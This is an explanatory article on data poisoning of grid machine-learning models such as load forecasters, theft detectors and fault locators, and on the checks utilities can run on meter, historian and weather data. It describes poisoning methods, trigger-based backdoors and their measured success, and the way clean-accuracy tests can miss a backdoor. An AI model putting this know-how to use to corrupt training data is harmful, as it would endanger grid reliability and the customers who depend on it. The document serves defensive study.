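# Poisoning of training data for grid machine-learning models

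## Background: grid models, their training data and what poisoning means

Electric utilities and grid operators use, or are considering, machine-learning models that forecast demand and renewable output, identify customers who may be stealing electricity, flag abnormal measurements and find faults on power lines. Each model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets so that the formula's outputs match stored records as closely as possible. Data poisoning means deliberately altering those records, or the answers attached to them, so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The attacker does not have to alter the model directly. The damage can continue after the attacker loses access to the data, because the altered records stay in the archive and are used again the next time a model is trained.

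The US Department of Energy counts data poisoning among the risks of using AI in the energy sector. According to Utility Dive, the department's cybersecurity office described in April 2024 how attackers could add or change training data to make a model "learn the wrong behavior". The office gave data on energy system operations as an example of what they might modify.

### The models and what they learn from

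A load forecaster predicts demand hours or days ahead from past demand, the calendar and the weather. Operators use the forecast to decide which power plants to start, how much each should produce and how much spare capacity to hold. They also use solar and wind forecasts, which come from models trained on weather data and past output. Overestimating demand wastes fuel and money, but the operator is left short of power if the wind forecast is too high.

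In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) built a small neural network that takes the last seven days of hourly loads (168 numbers) and returns the next day's average load. They trained it on data from 2004 and 2005 and tested it on data from 2006. Each training record has an input, which is a week of loads, and a label, which is the answer attached to the record, here the average load of the following day. In forecasting, the label also comes from stored meter readings, so with one training record per day, a single falsified day corrupts the label of one record and the inputs of the next seven.

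Theft detectors learn from customers' interval readings, labeled "theft" or "honest" where an inspection has confirmed which, and help the utility choose whom to inspect next. Anomaly detectors usually have no labels. They learn an anomaly baseline, a description of normal behavior, from past readings that the utility takes to be normal, and staff use their alarms to decide what to investigate. Fault locators learn from voltage and current recordings with labels such as "fault on line 12", and help the utility decide where to send a crew or which section to isolate.

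The strongest public evidence of actual use is for forecasting models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator that manages 90% of Texas's electric load, describes working tools that forecast the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. It also describes a price anomaly detector still in development. It mentions theft and fault detection as examples of what the power industry can do with machine learning, but not among ERCOT's own tools. When six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States met in September 2024, most were exploring machine learning for generation forecasts and for setting reserves, according to a brief from the Australian operator AEMO.

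It is harder to establish how often anyone retrains these models. ERCOT updates its forecasts every hour, but it can do that without retraining the model. The white paper calls for tuning "on a continuous basis" because the grid keeps changing, but gives no interval. The reasons to retrain differ by model. A load forecaster becomes less accurate as customers add solar panels and batteries, an anomaly baseline has to follow the seasons, a theft detector can improve with each batch of inspection results, and a fault locator may need new data whenever the utility rebuilds a feeder. Each retraining gives altered records another chance to affect the model.

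ERCOT also notes that a new model may use data that was not previously considered sensitive. An archive that a utility kept for billing or engineering studies becomes an input to operations once a model trains on it, but the utility may not have updated the archive's access rules.

### Poisoning, run-time manipulation and false data injection

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training records. In run-time manipulation, which the literature calls evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a model already in service.

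Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, manipulated a trained forecaster of a building's energy use at run time by making small, calculated changes to its inputs. Shifts averaging about 1% in the temperature settings and 7% in the occupancy figures raised its average error from 5.29% to 31.55%. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, used false temperatures from online weather services to push load forecasts in directions they chose. The models in both experiments were sound, so correct inputs would have restored their accuracy, whereas a poisoned model can keep making errors on correct inputs until someone retrains it on clean data.

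False data injection is an older term from power engineering. It refers to falsifying the grid's live measurements, on which operators and their software rely to judge the state of the network. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) describes one variety, the load redistribution attack, in which the attacker adds a change $\Delta Z_i$ to the reported load at each point $i$ of the network so that

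$$\sum_i \Delta Z_i = 0.$$

Taking 10 MW off one substation's reading and adding 10 MW to another's satisfies the condition. The total stays correct, so a check on the total alone will miss the change.

One falsified reading can belong to both categories. An attacker might alter a substation measurement to mislead the control room. The false value then enters the data historian, the database of time-stamped measurements from grid equipment, and an engineer later trains a forecaster on that data. The utility has to find the same bad record whether or not the attacker meant to affect the forecaster.

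### The attack as a two-level problem

Write the training set as $n$ records, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and let $f_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$. The attacker changes some inputs by $\delta_i$ and replaces some labels with $\tilde y_i$. Call the whole set of changes $\Delta$. The poisoning problem is then

$$\max_{\Delta \in B} \; H\big(\hat\theta(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\Delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

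The right-hand part describes the utility's ordinary training, in which it picks the parameters that minimize the training loss $\ell$, a penalty for wrong answers, on the records it has, unaware that some are false. In the left-hand part, the attacker searches the set of permitted changes $B$, which limits how many records they can alter and by how much, for the changes that do the most harm $H$ once the utility has finished training.

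A simple example illustrates the two levels. A utility forecasts Monday's load with a single number, which it fits to ten past Mondays, all at 100 MW, by minimizing squared error. The result is the average, 100 MW. An attacker who can alter two of the ten readings, by at most 20 MW each, raises both to 120 MW. Refitting then gives 104 MW, so every later Monday forecast is 4 MW too high. If the utility had minimized absolute error instead, the forecast would be the median, which is still 100 MW. Exposure therefore depends on how the utility fits the model as well as on who can access the data.

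The harm $H$ can be measured on the operating decisions that follow a forecast, rather than on forecast error, as Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *Mind the Intention*. They report that the attack that came closer to its intended false forecast did not always cost the grid more. A utility that tests its own exposure also has to choose which harm to measure, and it has to retrain the model on the altered history each time, since the harm appears only after fitting.

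### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

The crudest aim of poisoning is to lower a model's overall accuracy, which takes very little skill. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (August 2026) includes a test that flips 5, 10 or 20% of the training labels at random, which requires no knowledge of the model.

An attacker with something to gain will more often want to bias the model in a chosen direction, for example so that forecasts run high or a theft detector misses one pattern of consumption. NIST's nearest category, targeted poisoning, is narrower because it covers errors on a few chosen cases, while a steady upward bias in a load forecast affects every hour.

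The third aim is a backdoor, a behavior that the attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models for tabular data, defines the attacker's goal using $T(x)$, the input $x$ with the trigger added. The model should return the attacker's chosen answer for every $T(x)$, while its answers to ordinary inputs stay nearly unchanged. Clean accuracy measures how well the model does on inputs nobody has tampered with. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen answer, so 930 hits in 1,000 attempts is 93%.

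NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, since somebody has to present the trigger. This gives the defender a second place to stop the attack. But an accuracy test on clean data can miss a backdoor entirely, while it has a fair chance of exposing a general loss of accuracy.

The poisoning rate is the share of training records, meters or participants that the attacker has altered or controls. If 500 of 10,000 records are altered, the rate is 5%. Published rates need to be compared with care because they depend on the unit counted and the denominator used. An attacker who falsifies one month of a year's readings on 50 of 1,000 meters controls 5% of the meters but has altered about 0.4% of the readings. *CatBack* divides the number of inserted records by the number of clean ones, so adding 100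 false records to 900 clean ones gives a rate of 11%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 records would give 10%.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a "white-box" attack, they have the training data, the model's design and its training settings. NIST calls an attack "black-box" if the attacker can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and "gray-box" if the attacker's knowledge falls between these extremes, such as having similar data but not the model. White-box tests are useful to a defender as a worst case, but a successful one does not show that an outsider could do the same.

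### Measuring a forecaster's error

Two measures recur in the forecasting literature. With $y_m$ the actual load, $\hat y_m$ the forecast and $N$ the number of forecasts, root mean squared error (RMSE) is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(y_m-\hat y_m)^2}.$$

Errors of 3 MW and 4 MW give $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}$, or about 3.5 MW. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is

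$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\left|\frac{y_m-\hat y_m}{y_m}\right|.$$

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of a model's percentage errors. If a model forecasts 90 MW when the actual figure is 100 MW, and 210 MW when the actual figure is 200 MW, its errors are 10% and 5%, and its MAPE is 7.5%. Tang and colleagues' forecaster had a MAPE of 7.6% on untouched data, which they consider relatively low for a day-ahead forecast.

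Both measures ignore the direction of the error. A forecaster that runs 4 MW high every day gets the same RMSE as one that alternates between 4 MW high and 4 MW low, though only the first has the bias an attacker might want. The mean signed error (the average of forecast minus actual) distinguishes them, because it is +4 MW for the first and zero for the second. MAPE also becomes very large when the actual value is close to zero, as solar output is at dawn.

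### What researchers have studied, and what is on the public record

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed attacks on grid models and concluded that researchers had studied run-time manipulation far more than poisoning. They blame a common assumption that training is secure, and add that fewer of the poisoning papers propose new defenses. The poisoning papers they found cover load forecasters, theft detectors, smart-meter anomaly detectors and grid-event classifiers, among other targets.

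The claimed gap rests on the reviewers' reading of the field, since the review gives no count of the literature and covers nine works in its run-time sections and eight in its poisoning sections. The claim is probably right, though, because two years later Chen, Xie and colleagues still found that work on forecast-driven grid operation dealt mainly with run-time manipulation and false data injection.

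Since the review, some work on poisoning has turned to backdoors. In May 2026 Jean and Kuniyilh, in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported a successful backdoor in fault detection and location models at a poisoning rate of 10%. *Mind the Intention*, from June, covers backdoors in the forecasters that distribution networks use. It criticizes an earlier poisoning attack on forecasts for altering half of the training samples, too many to stay hidden. Studies of run-time attacks have also continued. One from July 2026, *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, mentions poisoning but does not study it.

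All of this is laboratory work. A search of research papers, government guidance and some trade reporting found no confirmed poisoning of a grid model in operation, though it did not cover incident databases or the latest news.

Forecasting papers do cite one incident. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, mentions a 2018 cyberattack on the US power grid in its passage on falsified data but gives no evidence that anyone poisoned a model. This probably refers to the attack of March 29, 2018 on Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company that handled billing, scheduling and document sharing for gas and electricity firms. Sobczak (2018), in *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat*, reported that at least five large energy companies cut their digital connections to the company, and that people familiar with the response suspected ransomware, which locks files until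 the victim pays. The article mentions concern about corrupted files but does not mention altered training data.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no grid model has been poisoned. A poisoned forecasting model looks much like a poor one, and a utility that never compares its training data with an independent copy may be unable to tell them apart. ERCOT's experience with unintentional errors suggests that bad data can be hard to detect. Most of its pricing anomalies came from erroneous input data, and its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

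## Checking smart-meter readings and protecting stored grid histories

A utility can check its training data against an independent copy, but the comparison will miss any change made before the data was copied, because both versions will contain it. The utility therefore also needs to know what route each reading took and who could have changed it on the way.

### From the meter to the training table

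A smart meter keeps two records of a customer's electricity use. Its register holds a running total, and its memory holds the energy used in each interval, often 15 or 30 minutes. A customer who bypasses the meter lowers both records. A technician who enters the wrong scaling factor can do the same by accident, and malicious software could do it to many meters at once. *Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections* (Tang, Ten and Schneider, 2019) cites a 2009 demonstration of malware that spread from meter to meter.

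Smart-meter readings travel by radio, mobile network or power line to the head-end system, the central software that collects them. An intruder could alter them on an unprotected link, and an administrator could alter them after they arrive. The head end passes them to a meter data management system, which runs validation, estimation and editing (VEE), the utility's routine for testing readings and filling gaps. Oracle's *About VEE* describes a commercial product in which readings can also come from an estimation process or from a user who enters them by hand. The product keeps the values from before and after VEE, so a reviewer can see what the routine changed. The tests are adjustable, according to Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules*. Someone with access to the settings could change which readings the system flags without editing any readings.

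Finally, an analyst's script copies the data into a training table, often after adding up meter readings by feeder (the line that supplies a neighborhood) and matching the totals to weather records. This script runs after VEE, so the billing checks will not catch a mistake or deliberate change in it unless the utility runs them again.

A 2007 study by the US laboratory Sandia listed the main threats to smart-meter systems in order of capability: customers, insiders, terrorists and nation-states. Insiders probably matter most for training data, because an employee or contractor with the right account can edit thousands of readings, while a dishonest customer can usually falsify only one meter.

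### How VEE works

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has published exact thresholds for VEE in its *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data*. Utilities, meter makers and other companies approved the interval rules in July 1998 by 19 votes to 1, according to CPUC's *Requirements for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data* (1998). A utility may use other thresholds today, but the main tests are still recognizable in current software.

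| Test | A reading passes if | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The meter is within 3 minutes of standard time | Clock drift |
| Missing intervals | The number of intervals received equals the number expected | Gaps, clock errors |
| Sum | The intervals add up to the change in the register, within two meter multipliers | Crossed channels, wrong scaling factors |
| Spike | The day's highest interval exceeds the third highest by no more than 180% | Transmission errors, meter tests |
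| Reactive energy | Reactive energy is at most 4 pulses when active energy is zero | Meter malfunction |
| High/low | Average daily use is within 50% of the same billing month last year | Slow or fast meters, wrong scaling factors, theft |

A pulse is the unit the meter counts in. The spike test applies only on days when the highest interval is above 10 pulses, because a customer who uses very little electricity can easily triple their consumption by switching on a kettle. If the third-highest interval is 10 pulses, the highest can reach 28 before the day's data fails the test. The meter multiplier is the factor by which a large customer's equipment scales down current and voltage before they reach the meter. It is 1 for an ordinary household meter, so the sum test typically allows a difference of 2 kWh.

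The high/low test is much looser. A household that averaged 30 kWh a day last July passes this July with anything from 15 to 45 kWh a day. If last year's data are missing, the test uses the previous month instead. If neither is available, the operator skips the test.

A reading that fails a test can still be accepted. Staff can reread the meter, look for the same pattern on similar days or ask the customer. If they find the reading reasonable, they mark it "verified" and it counts as valid. If a customer's genuine readings keep failing for three months, that customer can get looser thresholds, and readings that pass the looser thresholds carry no special mark. An auditor therefore needs the list of customers with modified tests as well as the flags on the readings.

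When staff cannot justify a reading, the system estimates it. For a gap of two hours or less, it draws a straight line between the valid readings on either side. For a longer gap, it averages the three nearest matching weekdays with valid data from the current billing period and up to 90 days before the gap. In the rulebook's example, the system would fill Tuesday, June 2, 1998 from May 19, May 26 and June 9. If there is no matching weekday, it uses similar days or, failing those, a typical profile for the customer's class.

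The operator may not base estimates on other estimates, and must record, for every interval, which tests the reading failed and which method produced the estimate. But a falsified reading that passed every test is "valid" under these rules and can be used in an estimate. If an estimate averages three reference days and a false reading adds 30 kWh to one of them, the estimate is 10 kWh too high.

Australia's rules are similar. AEMO's 2022 draft *Metrology Procedure* also limits straight-line estimates to two hours, and allows an average over the preceding four weeks for longer gaps. It gives priority to data from a second "check" meter where one exists. Each reading carries a flag: A for actual, S for a temporary substitute, E for an estimate that runs into the future and F for a final substitute. The metering company can later replace an A reading with another A, an S or an F. AEMO's *November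 2024 Consolidation* (2024) describes a later change that added reason codes, which show recipients more exactly why and how the company substituted a reading.

### Estimates in the training history

Validating, editing and estimating (VEE) rules are designed for billing. The California Public Utilities Commission describes its VEE tests as a way to find problems at the meter, and it exempts data that won't be used for billing. The high/low test is partly meant to catch theft, so the rules do consider dishonest customers, but none of the tests addresses someone who alters many readings slightly to influence a model. Billing also requires a number for every interval, including those the meter failed to record, whereas leaving the value missing might be better for forecasting than making one up.

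Filling gaps in smart-meter data can introduce many estimated values. Deployed systems lack 3 to 4% of their readings, according to *Data-Driven Copy-Paste Imputation for Energy Time Series* (2021). If a forecaster for a single customer takes a week of 168 hourly loads as input, and 4% of hours were missing at random, only about 0.1% of weeks ($0.96^{168}$) would contain no estimates. Real gaps come in runs, so the true share is higher. In the meter network that *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values* (2026) analyzed, missing readings peaked at 02:00, at 06:00 and between 09:00 and 11:00, so any distortion from estimates would fall mostly on those hours.

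Straight-line estimates flatten the recorded load. Suppose a household uses 1.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 kWh in four consecutive half-hours while cooking dinner, and the meter loses all four readings. If the readings before and after the gap are 0.6 and 0.8 kWh, a straight line fills it with 0.64, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76 kWh. The recorded total is then 2.8 kWh instead of 6.2, and the evening peak is missing from the history. *SmartMeterFM* (2026) measured this effect using the average change in load from one 15-minute interval to the next. Straight-line interpolation kept 2% of the real figure, while a model trained to generate realistic load profiles kept 93%. The loss under ordinary VEE should be smaller, because at least some of the gaps in that test lasted for days, much longer than the rulebooks allow a straight line to cover.

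Averaging similar days causes a different problem. If a meter fails on the hottest Tuesday of the summer, the estimate comes from three milder Tuesdays. The training table then pairs extreme heat with ordinary demand, and a forecasting model trained on enough such pairs will underestimate demand in the next heat wave.

It is unclear how much the estimates from validation, estimation and editing (VEE) affect forecasters trained on them. *Bridging Smart Meter Gaps* (Sartipi, Potenciano Menci and Delgado Fernandez, 2025) warns that gaps can bias consumption analyses and hinder predictions, but its experiments compare methods of filling the gaps. A search found no study that trained the same forecaster with and without VEE's estimates and compared the results. A utility can do this if it has kept the flags that mark estimated readings. It would train one model on the full history and another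 on the history without the estimated intervals, then test both on measured readings only. Many training tables have no column for these flags, and adding one would make the test possible.

The share of temporary values in an extract also depends on when it is taken. The July 2025 version of AEMO's *Service Level Procedure* (2025) sets targets for the share of remotely read data that must carry an A or F flag. The target is 95% at the preliminary stage, 98% at the "final" stage, 99.5% after about four months and 99.9% after about six. A model trained on recent weeks may therefore learn from far more temporary values than one trained on last year's data, and two extracts of the same week, taken months apart, can differ even if nobody has tampered with them. Data that meets these targets can still include values that were not measured, because F marks a substitute that the metering company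 does not expect to replace.

### Comparing the meters with their feeder

Suppose all the meters on one feeder begin to report 4% less energy than customers use. Customers use 9,500 kWh a day, street lights without meters use 100 kWh, and the lines and transformers lose 400 kWh as heat. The instrument at the head of the feeder, where the line leaves the substation, measures 10,000 kWh, while the customers' meters report 9,120 kWh.

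The interval tests are little help here. Lowering every reading by 4% leaves the spike ratio unchanged, and a 4% drop is far below the high/low limit of 50%. The result of the sum test depends on whether the register was changed too. If the register is also 4% low, it matches the intervals and the meter passes. If someone lowered only the stored intervals of a household that uses 900 kWh a month, the intervals total 36 kWh less than the register, and the household clearly fails. The sum test catches this only if the intervals were changed before it ran, or if the utility repeats it on the training table.

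Comparing the meters with the feeder can show the gap in either case. Let $F$ be the energy measured at the head of the feeder, $M_i$ the energy reported by meter $i$, $L$ the estimated losses and $U$ the estimated unmetered use. The unexplained energy is

$$r = F - \sum_i M_i - L - U.$$

Before the change, $r$ was $10{,}000 - 9{,}500 - 400 - 100 = 0$. It is now 380 kWh a day, or 3.8% of the feeder's total.

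Detection depends on the threshold. Tang, Ten and Schneider propose a similar comparison, but act only when the discrepancy exceeds 20% of normal consumption, because their next step is to reroute power through the network to find the falsified meters. They demonstrate this on a simulated network with two feeders and six load points. Their threshold is reasonable for avoiding expensive switching, but much too high for deciding whether to trust a training set. AEMO uses stricter limits where a check meter exists. It accepts an error of up to 1% per interval when comparing the energy that flows into and out of a common connection point in a substation, and up to 5% when the check meter is at the far end of a line or across a transformer. A gap of 3.8% would fail the first limit and pass the second. AEMO did not write either limit for a feeder full of households, whose losses are harder to estimate.

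The feeder's own history provides a better threshold. If $r$ normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 100 kWh, a jump of 380 kWh stands out. If the falsified meters carry only a tenth of the customers' load, the gap is 38 kWh, which is too small to notice on a single day. Averaging over 30 days reduces the random variation to about 18 kWh if the daily errors are independent. The shift is then about two standard errors, which is enough to justify a closer look, though errors that follow the weather would weaken the evidence.

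The comparison can fail for several reasons:

- **Unknown losses.** Losses in a wire rise with the square of the current, so a fixed percentage is wrong on both quiet and busy days. If the true losses in the example were 600 kWh and the utility assumed 400, it would see an unexplained 200 kWh with perfectly honest meters. A constant error matters less if the utility watches for changes in $r$, but that does not help when the falsification is older than the history.
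- **Unmetered load.** Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, list street lighting, public infrastructure and advertising displays as supplies whose estimated use can be wrong. Someone who taps a line ahead of the meter also opens a gap, although every meter is correct.
- **Rooftop solar.** Power that one customer exports can supply a neighbor without passing the head of the feeder. The sum must therefore subtract exports from imports. If the training table contains imports only, 380 kWh of exports would exactly hide the 380 kWh shortfall in the example. On sunny days the flow at the head of the feeder can also fall close to zero, which makes a percentage limit useless.
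- **Changes to the network.** When operators switch a group of customers to another feeder, one feeder appears to lose energy and the other to gain it until someone updates the list of which meter belongs where.

Errors that cancel out are harder to detect. The load redistribution attack in the previous section leaves the total unchanged, and falsified meters could do the same if some read high and others low. A utility can leave less room for this by repeating the comparison for smaller groups of meters, such as those on a single street transformer. Banerjee and colleagues propose checks at several levels, from the home to the building, the neighborhood and the control center. But each extra level needs its own trustworthy measurement, and many street transformers have no meter.

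The two sides of the comparison also have to be independent. The feeder measurement usually comes through the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which control rooms use to read and operate remote equipment. AEMO allows metering companies to fill gaps with SCADA data, or to calculate a missing flow from the other flows at the same point. Both methods are sensible, but the filled intervals will agree with the SCADA data because of how they were produced, so a utility should exclude them from the balance check.

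AEMO also publishes trends in "unaccounted for energy" for each local area, according to its *Metering procedures, guidelines and processes*. This is the same idea on a larger scale. A rise in one area gives a forecasting team reason to check the meters there before retraining, although the team cannot tell from the rise alone whether the cause is theft, a bad loss estimate or falsified data.

### From substation sensor to data historian

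A substation measurement starts at an instrument transformer, which reduces a high voltage or a large current to a level that electronics can handle. A relay or other device turns the signal into a number and sends it through the SCADA system to the data historian. A technician can change a scaling factor in the device, a control-room operator can type in a value when a sensor fails, and a historian administrator can edit archived values. An engineer then exports the values used to train a model.

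Historians often compress their data, because a sensor that reports every second produces more than 31 million values a year. A simple method stores a new value only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, called the dead band. With a dead band of 0.5 MW and a stored value of 20.0 MW, the historian would discard readings of 20.1, 20.3 and 19.8 MW and store 20.7 MW. Other methods discard any point that lies close enough to a straight line between its neighbors. When an engineer requests one value per minute, the historian reconstructs the values it did not store, usually without marking them as reconstructed.

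Compression affects security as well as accuracy, because changing one stored record can corrupt many training values. For example, a historian might store 20 MW at 12:00, 12:30 and 13:00 and connect the points with straight lines. If someone changes the middle value to 22 MW, an auditor would count one altered record, but a model trained on a one-minute extract would receive 59 wrong values. The average for the hour would also rise from 20 to 21 MW. Published poisoning rates, which already depend on the unit counted, therefore do not translate directly into the number of edits an attacker needs to make in a historian.

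Most data historians attach a quality flag to each value, such as "good", "bad" or "manually entered". The flag describes the condition of the sensor and its connection, so a device with the wrong scaling factor can send false values marked "good" for years, and so can an intruder. The flags are still worth keeping because they identify values that operators typed in and periods when a sensor had failed. Exports to a spreadsheet or training table often omit them.

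Values can also arrive late. When a communications link fails, many devices store their readings and send them with the original time stamps once the link returns. Engineers may also reload a month of data after discovering that a sensor was badly calibrated. Both kinds of backfilling are normal, and both add or change values in the stored history, which someone who wants to poison a model also has to do. In some configurations, the new value replaces the old one and leaves no record of the change.

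The simplest remedy is to store two times with every value, one for the measurement and one for its arrival. A March reading that arrives in October, a week before retraining, needs an explanation. In Australia, AEMO already requires metering companies to store when each reading entered the database and to keep a full audit trail with version control. They must be able to reproduce any output from its source data for at least seven years.

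### Protecting the stored copy

Separate write permissions limit who can alter the history. The collection software needs to add new values but not edit old ones, a training program only needs to read, and only a few people need to make corrections. AEMO requires metering companies to give each user a unique login and to restrict the underlying database tables to named administrators. The same controls would suit a data historian, where a shared engineering account makes it impossible to tell who edited a value. Administrators could still alter the data, so someone outside their team should hold the audit log.

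An append-only copy goes further because its software allows new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting existing ones. The utility enters each correction as a new record that references the old one and includes a reason. It can then rebuild the history as it stood on any date and compare the data used to train last year's model with the current version of the same months. Large legitimate corrections also become easier to review. Under the CPUC rules, for example, the operator can multiply every interval in a period by a correction factor when a meter has been running slow. A false correction would look like a real one in the final numbers, so reviewers can tell them apart only from the record of who approved the factor and which meter test supports it.

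Hashing can reveal changes made to an extract after it leaves the database. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing one reading in the file produces a different fingerprint. The utility calculates the hash when it makes the extract, stores it somewhere the file's editors cannot reach, and then recalculates it just before training to check that the two match. A digital signature adds proof of which system or person issued the file. Neither method shows that the readings were true, so if someone altered the historian before the extract was hashed, the extract will still pass every later check.

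The utility has to go back to the source device to find that kind of change. Meters and many substation devices store recent readings, so staff can compare a random sample with the archive before the device overwrites them. If someone has altered the stored readings of 1% of meters, checking 300 random meters gives about a 95% chance of including at least one of them ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). If 0.1% were altered, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. The comparison has to cover the altered dates and should use the archived values from before VEE, since legitimate estimates will differ from what the device holds.

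If a device was itself falsified, its readings will match the archive and the device check will miss the problem, but the feeder comparison may still show the discrepancy. Neither the device check nor a feeder comparison run on the archive will detect an edit made only to the training table. A utility that can run only one regular check of its load data should probably run the feeder comparison on the training table after all processing, because that covers changes at every earlier stage.

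## Checking weather and vendor data before training

Utility staff can check the load figures in a training table by comparing meter readings with those of their feeder. A load-forecasting model also learns from weather data, which usually comes from outside the utility, so staff cannot reread the thermometer or inspect the vendor's audit log. *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting* (Sobhani, Hong and Martin, 2020) reports that raw records from local weather stations often have gaps and wrong readings, so many power companies buy checked data from commercial vendors. The checked data can still have many defects, but many forecasting staff trust it completely.

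### What utilities buy and who can change it

| Data | Who could alter it | Why past values may change |
|---|---|---|
| Station observations | Anyone who can reach the sensor, weather service staff | Later corrections |
| Reanalysis | The weather center that produces it | A final version replaces a preliminary one |
| Commercial forecasts and histories | The vendor, an intruder in its delivery system | The vendor applies a new method to old dates |
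| Citizen weather stations | The owner, the company that collects the readings | Stations move or disappear, filters change |
| Satellite irradiance | The provider that processes the images | The provider reprocesses the whole archive |
| Pre-trained models | The vendor, anyone with access to its training data | A new version appears under the old name |
| Benchmark datasets | The publisher, any site that hosts a copy | Someone corrects or edits a copy |

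A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a regular grid, using a weather model and old observations. It is convenient for training because it has no gaps. The European weather center ECMWF releases recent days of its ERA5 reanalysis in preliminary form and replaces them with final values two to three months later. Satellite irradiance is an estimate of the sunlight reaching the ground, calculated from images of clouds. Solar forecasters use it where nobody has measured sunlight directly.

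Public weather centers generally announce their revisions. But if a utility's script downloads the full history before each retraining, new values can replace old ones without anyone at the utility reading the announcement. Whether a commercial vendor has to give notice depends on the contract.

It can also be hard to tell where a vendor's number came from. The Weather Company, a large American vendor, says a value may come from one official station or from several sources combined. Its system also takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations, according to Claims Journal (2026). A utility that buys such data should ask which stations contributed to each value, because the vendor can change the mix without renaming the column.

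False observations can affect a commercial forecast even if nobody tampers with the vendor's systems. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack on AI weather models of the kind used in GenCast, Google DeepMind's forecaster. Changing less than 0.1% of the observations, about as much as one satellite supplies, fabricated heat waves and hurricanes in the forecast. The attack manipulates the weather model at run time, but the false forecasts could still end up in a utility's training data.

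Pre-trained models are harder to check than weather data because the vendor trained them on data the utility may never see. A matching hash confirms only that the file is the one the vendor released. The utility can at least test the model on a trusted reference set, a small dataset that it protects and checks independently, and repeat the test whenever the vendor sends an update. For a benchmark dataset, the utility can compare its copy with the original publisher's.

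### Why temperature matters so much to a load model

Electricity demand is usually lowest in mild weather. It rises in the cold as customers heat their homes, and in the heat as they switch on air conditioning, so a plot of load against temperature is roughly U-shaped. *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection* (Sobhani, 2017) puts the bottom of the U at about 60°F (16°C) in data from one US utility.

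In a standard benchmark model for load forecasting, a false temperature affects most of the formula. The model uses temperature, its square and its cube, and fits their effects separately for each month and each hour of the day. Its only other terms are calendar terms and a long-term trend.

Chen and colleagues measured how false temperatures affect a trained load-forecasting model. They trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the rest. The dataset combined hourly loads for Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017 with day-ahead weather forecasts for several Swiss cities from the online service Dark Sky. The attacker could change the forecast temperatures by a few degrees but could not see the model's parameters. In one version of the attack, the attacker could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the other, the attacker trained a substitute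 model on the real model's training data. This second version assumes favorable conditions for the attacker, and the researchers note that a different or smaller dataset could weaken the attack.

Changing the temperature data by up to 4°F (2.2°C) raised the networks' mean absolute percentage errors from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Even changes of at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system whose load normally ranges from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Real demand from Swiss customers would probably change much less if the weather warmed by one degree. The forecast moved so far because the attack used the pattern of changes to which the model was most sensitive.

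The researchers then simulated a power system in which an operator used the false forecasts to schedule seven generators a day ahead. When the forecasts were too high, the operator started plants that the system did not need. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost. Forecasts that were too low did more harm. With changes of up to 4°F, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 of 70 days, depending on the version of the attack.

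These results come from a simplified simulation. It kept a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, well below the forecast errors, and a real operator could often correct the schedule during the day. It also left out power line limits, which could make the damage worse. A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added a network and again found that false temperatures could force the operator to cut off customers.

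Both experiments manipulated inputs at run time. They show that a load forecaster can be very sensitive to temperature, which is a good reason to protect the stored history. But the figures of 9–13% don't measure the effect of data poisoning, because a model trained on false temperatures would adjust its parameters to them.

Suppose summer load rises by 100 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, and every stored temperature is 2°F too high. The model learns to associate the load of a 90°F day with a reading of 92°F. If the live forecasts are correct, it will predict 200 MW too little on every hot day. If the live forecasts are also 2°F too high, the two errors cancel. A utility should therefore check its training history and live feed against each other as well as against the real weather. The same mismatch can also arise without an attacker, when a supplier closes. Dark Sky shut its service to outside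 developers in 2023, so anyone who had trained on its data had to find a new feed.

### Tampering with weather stations

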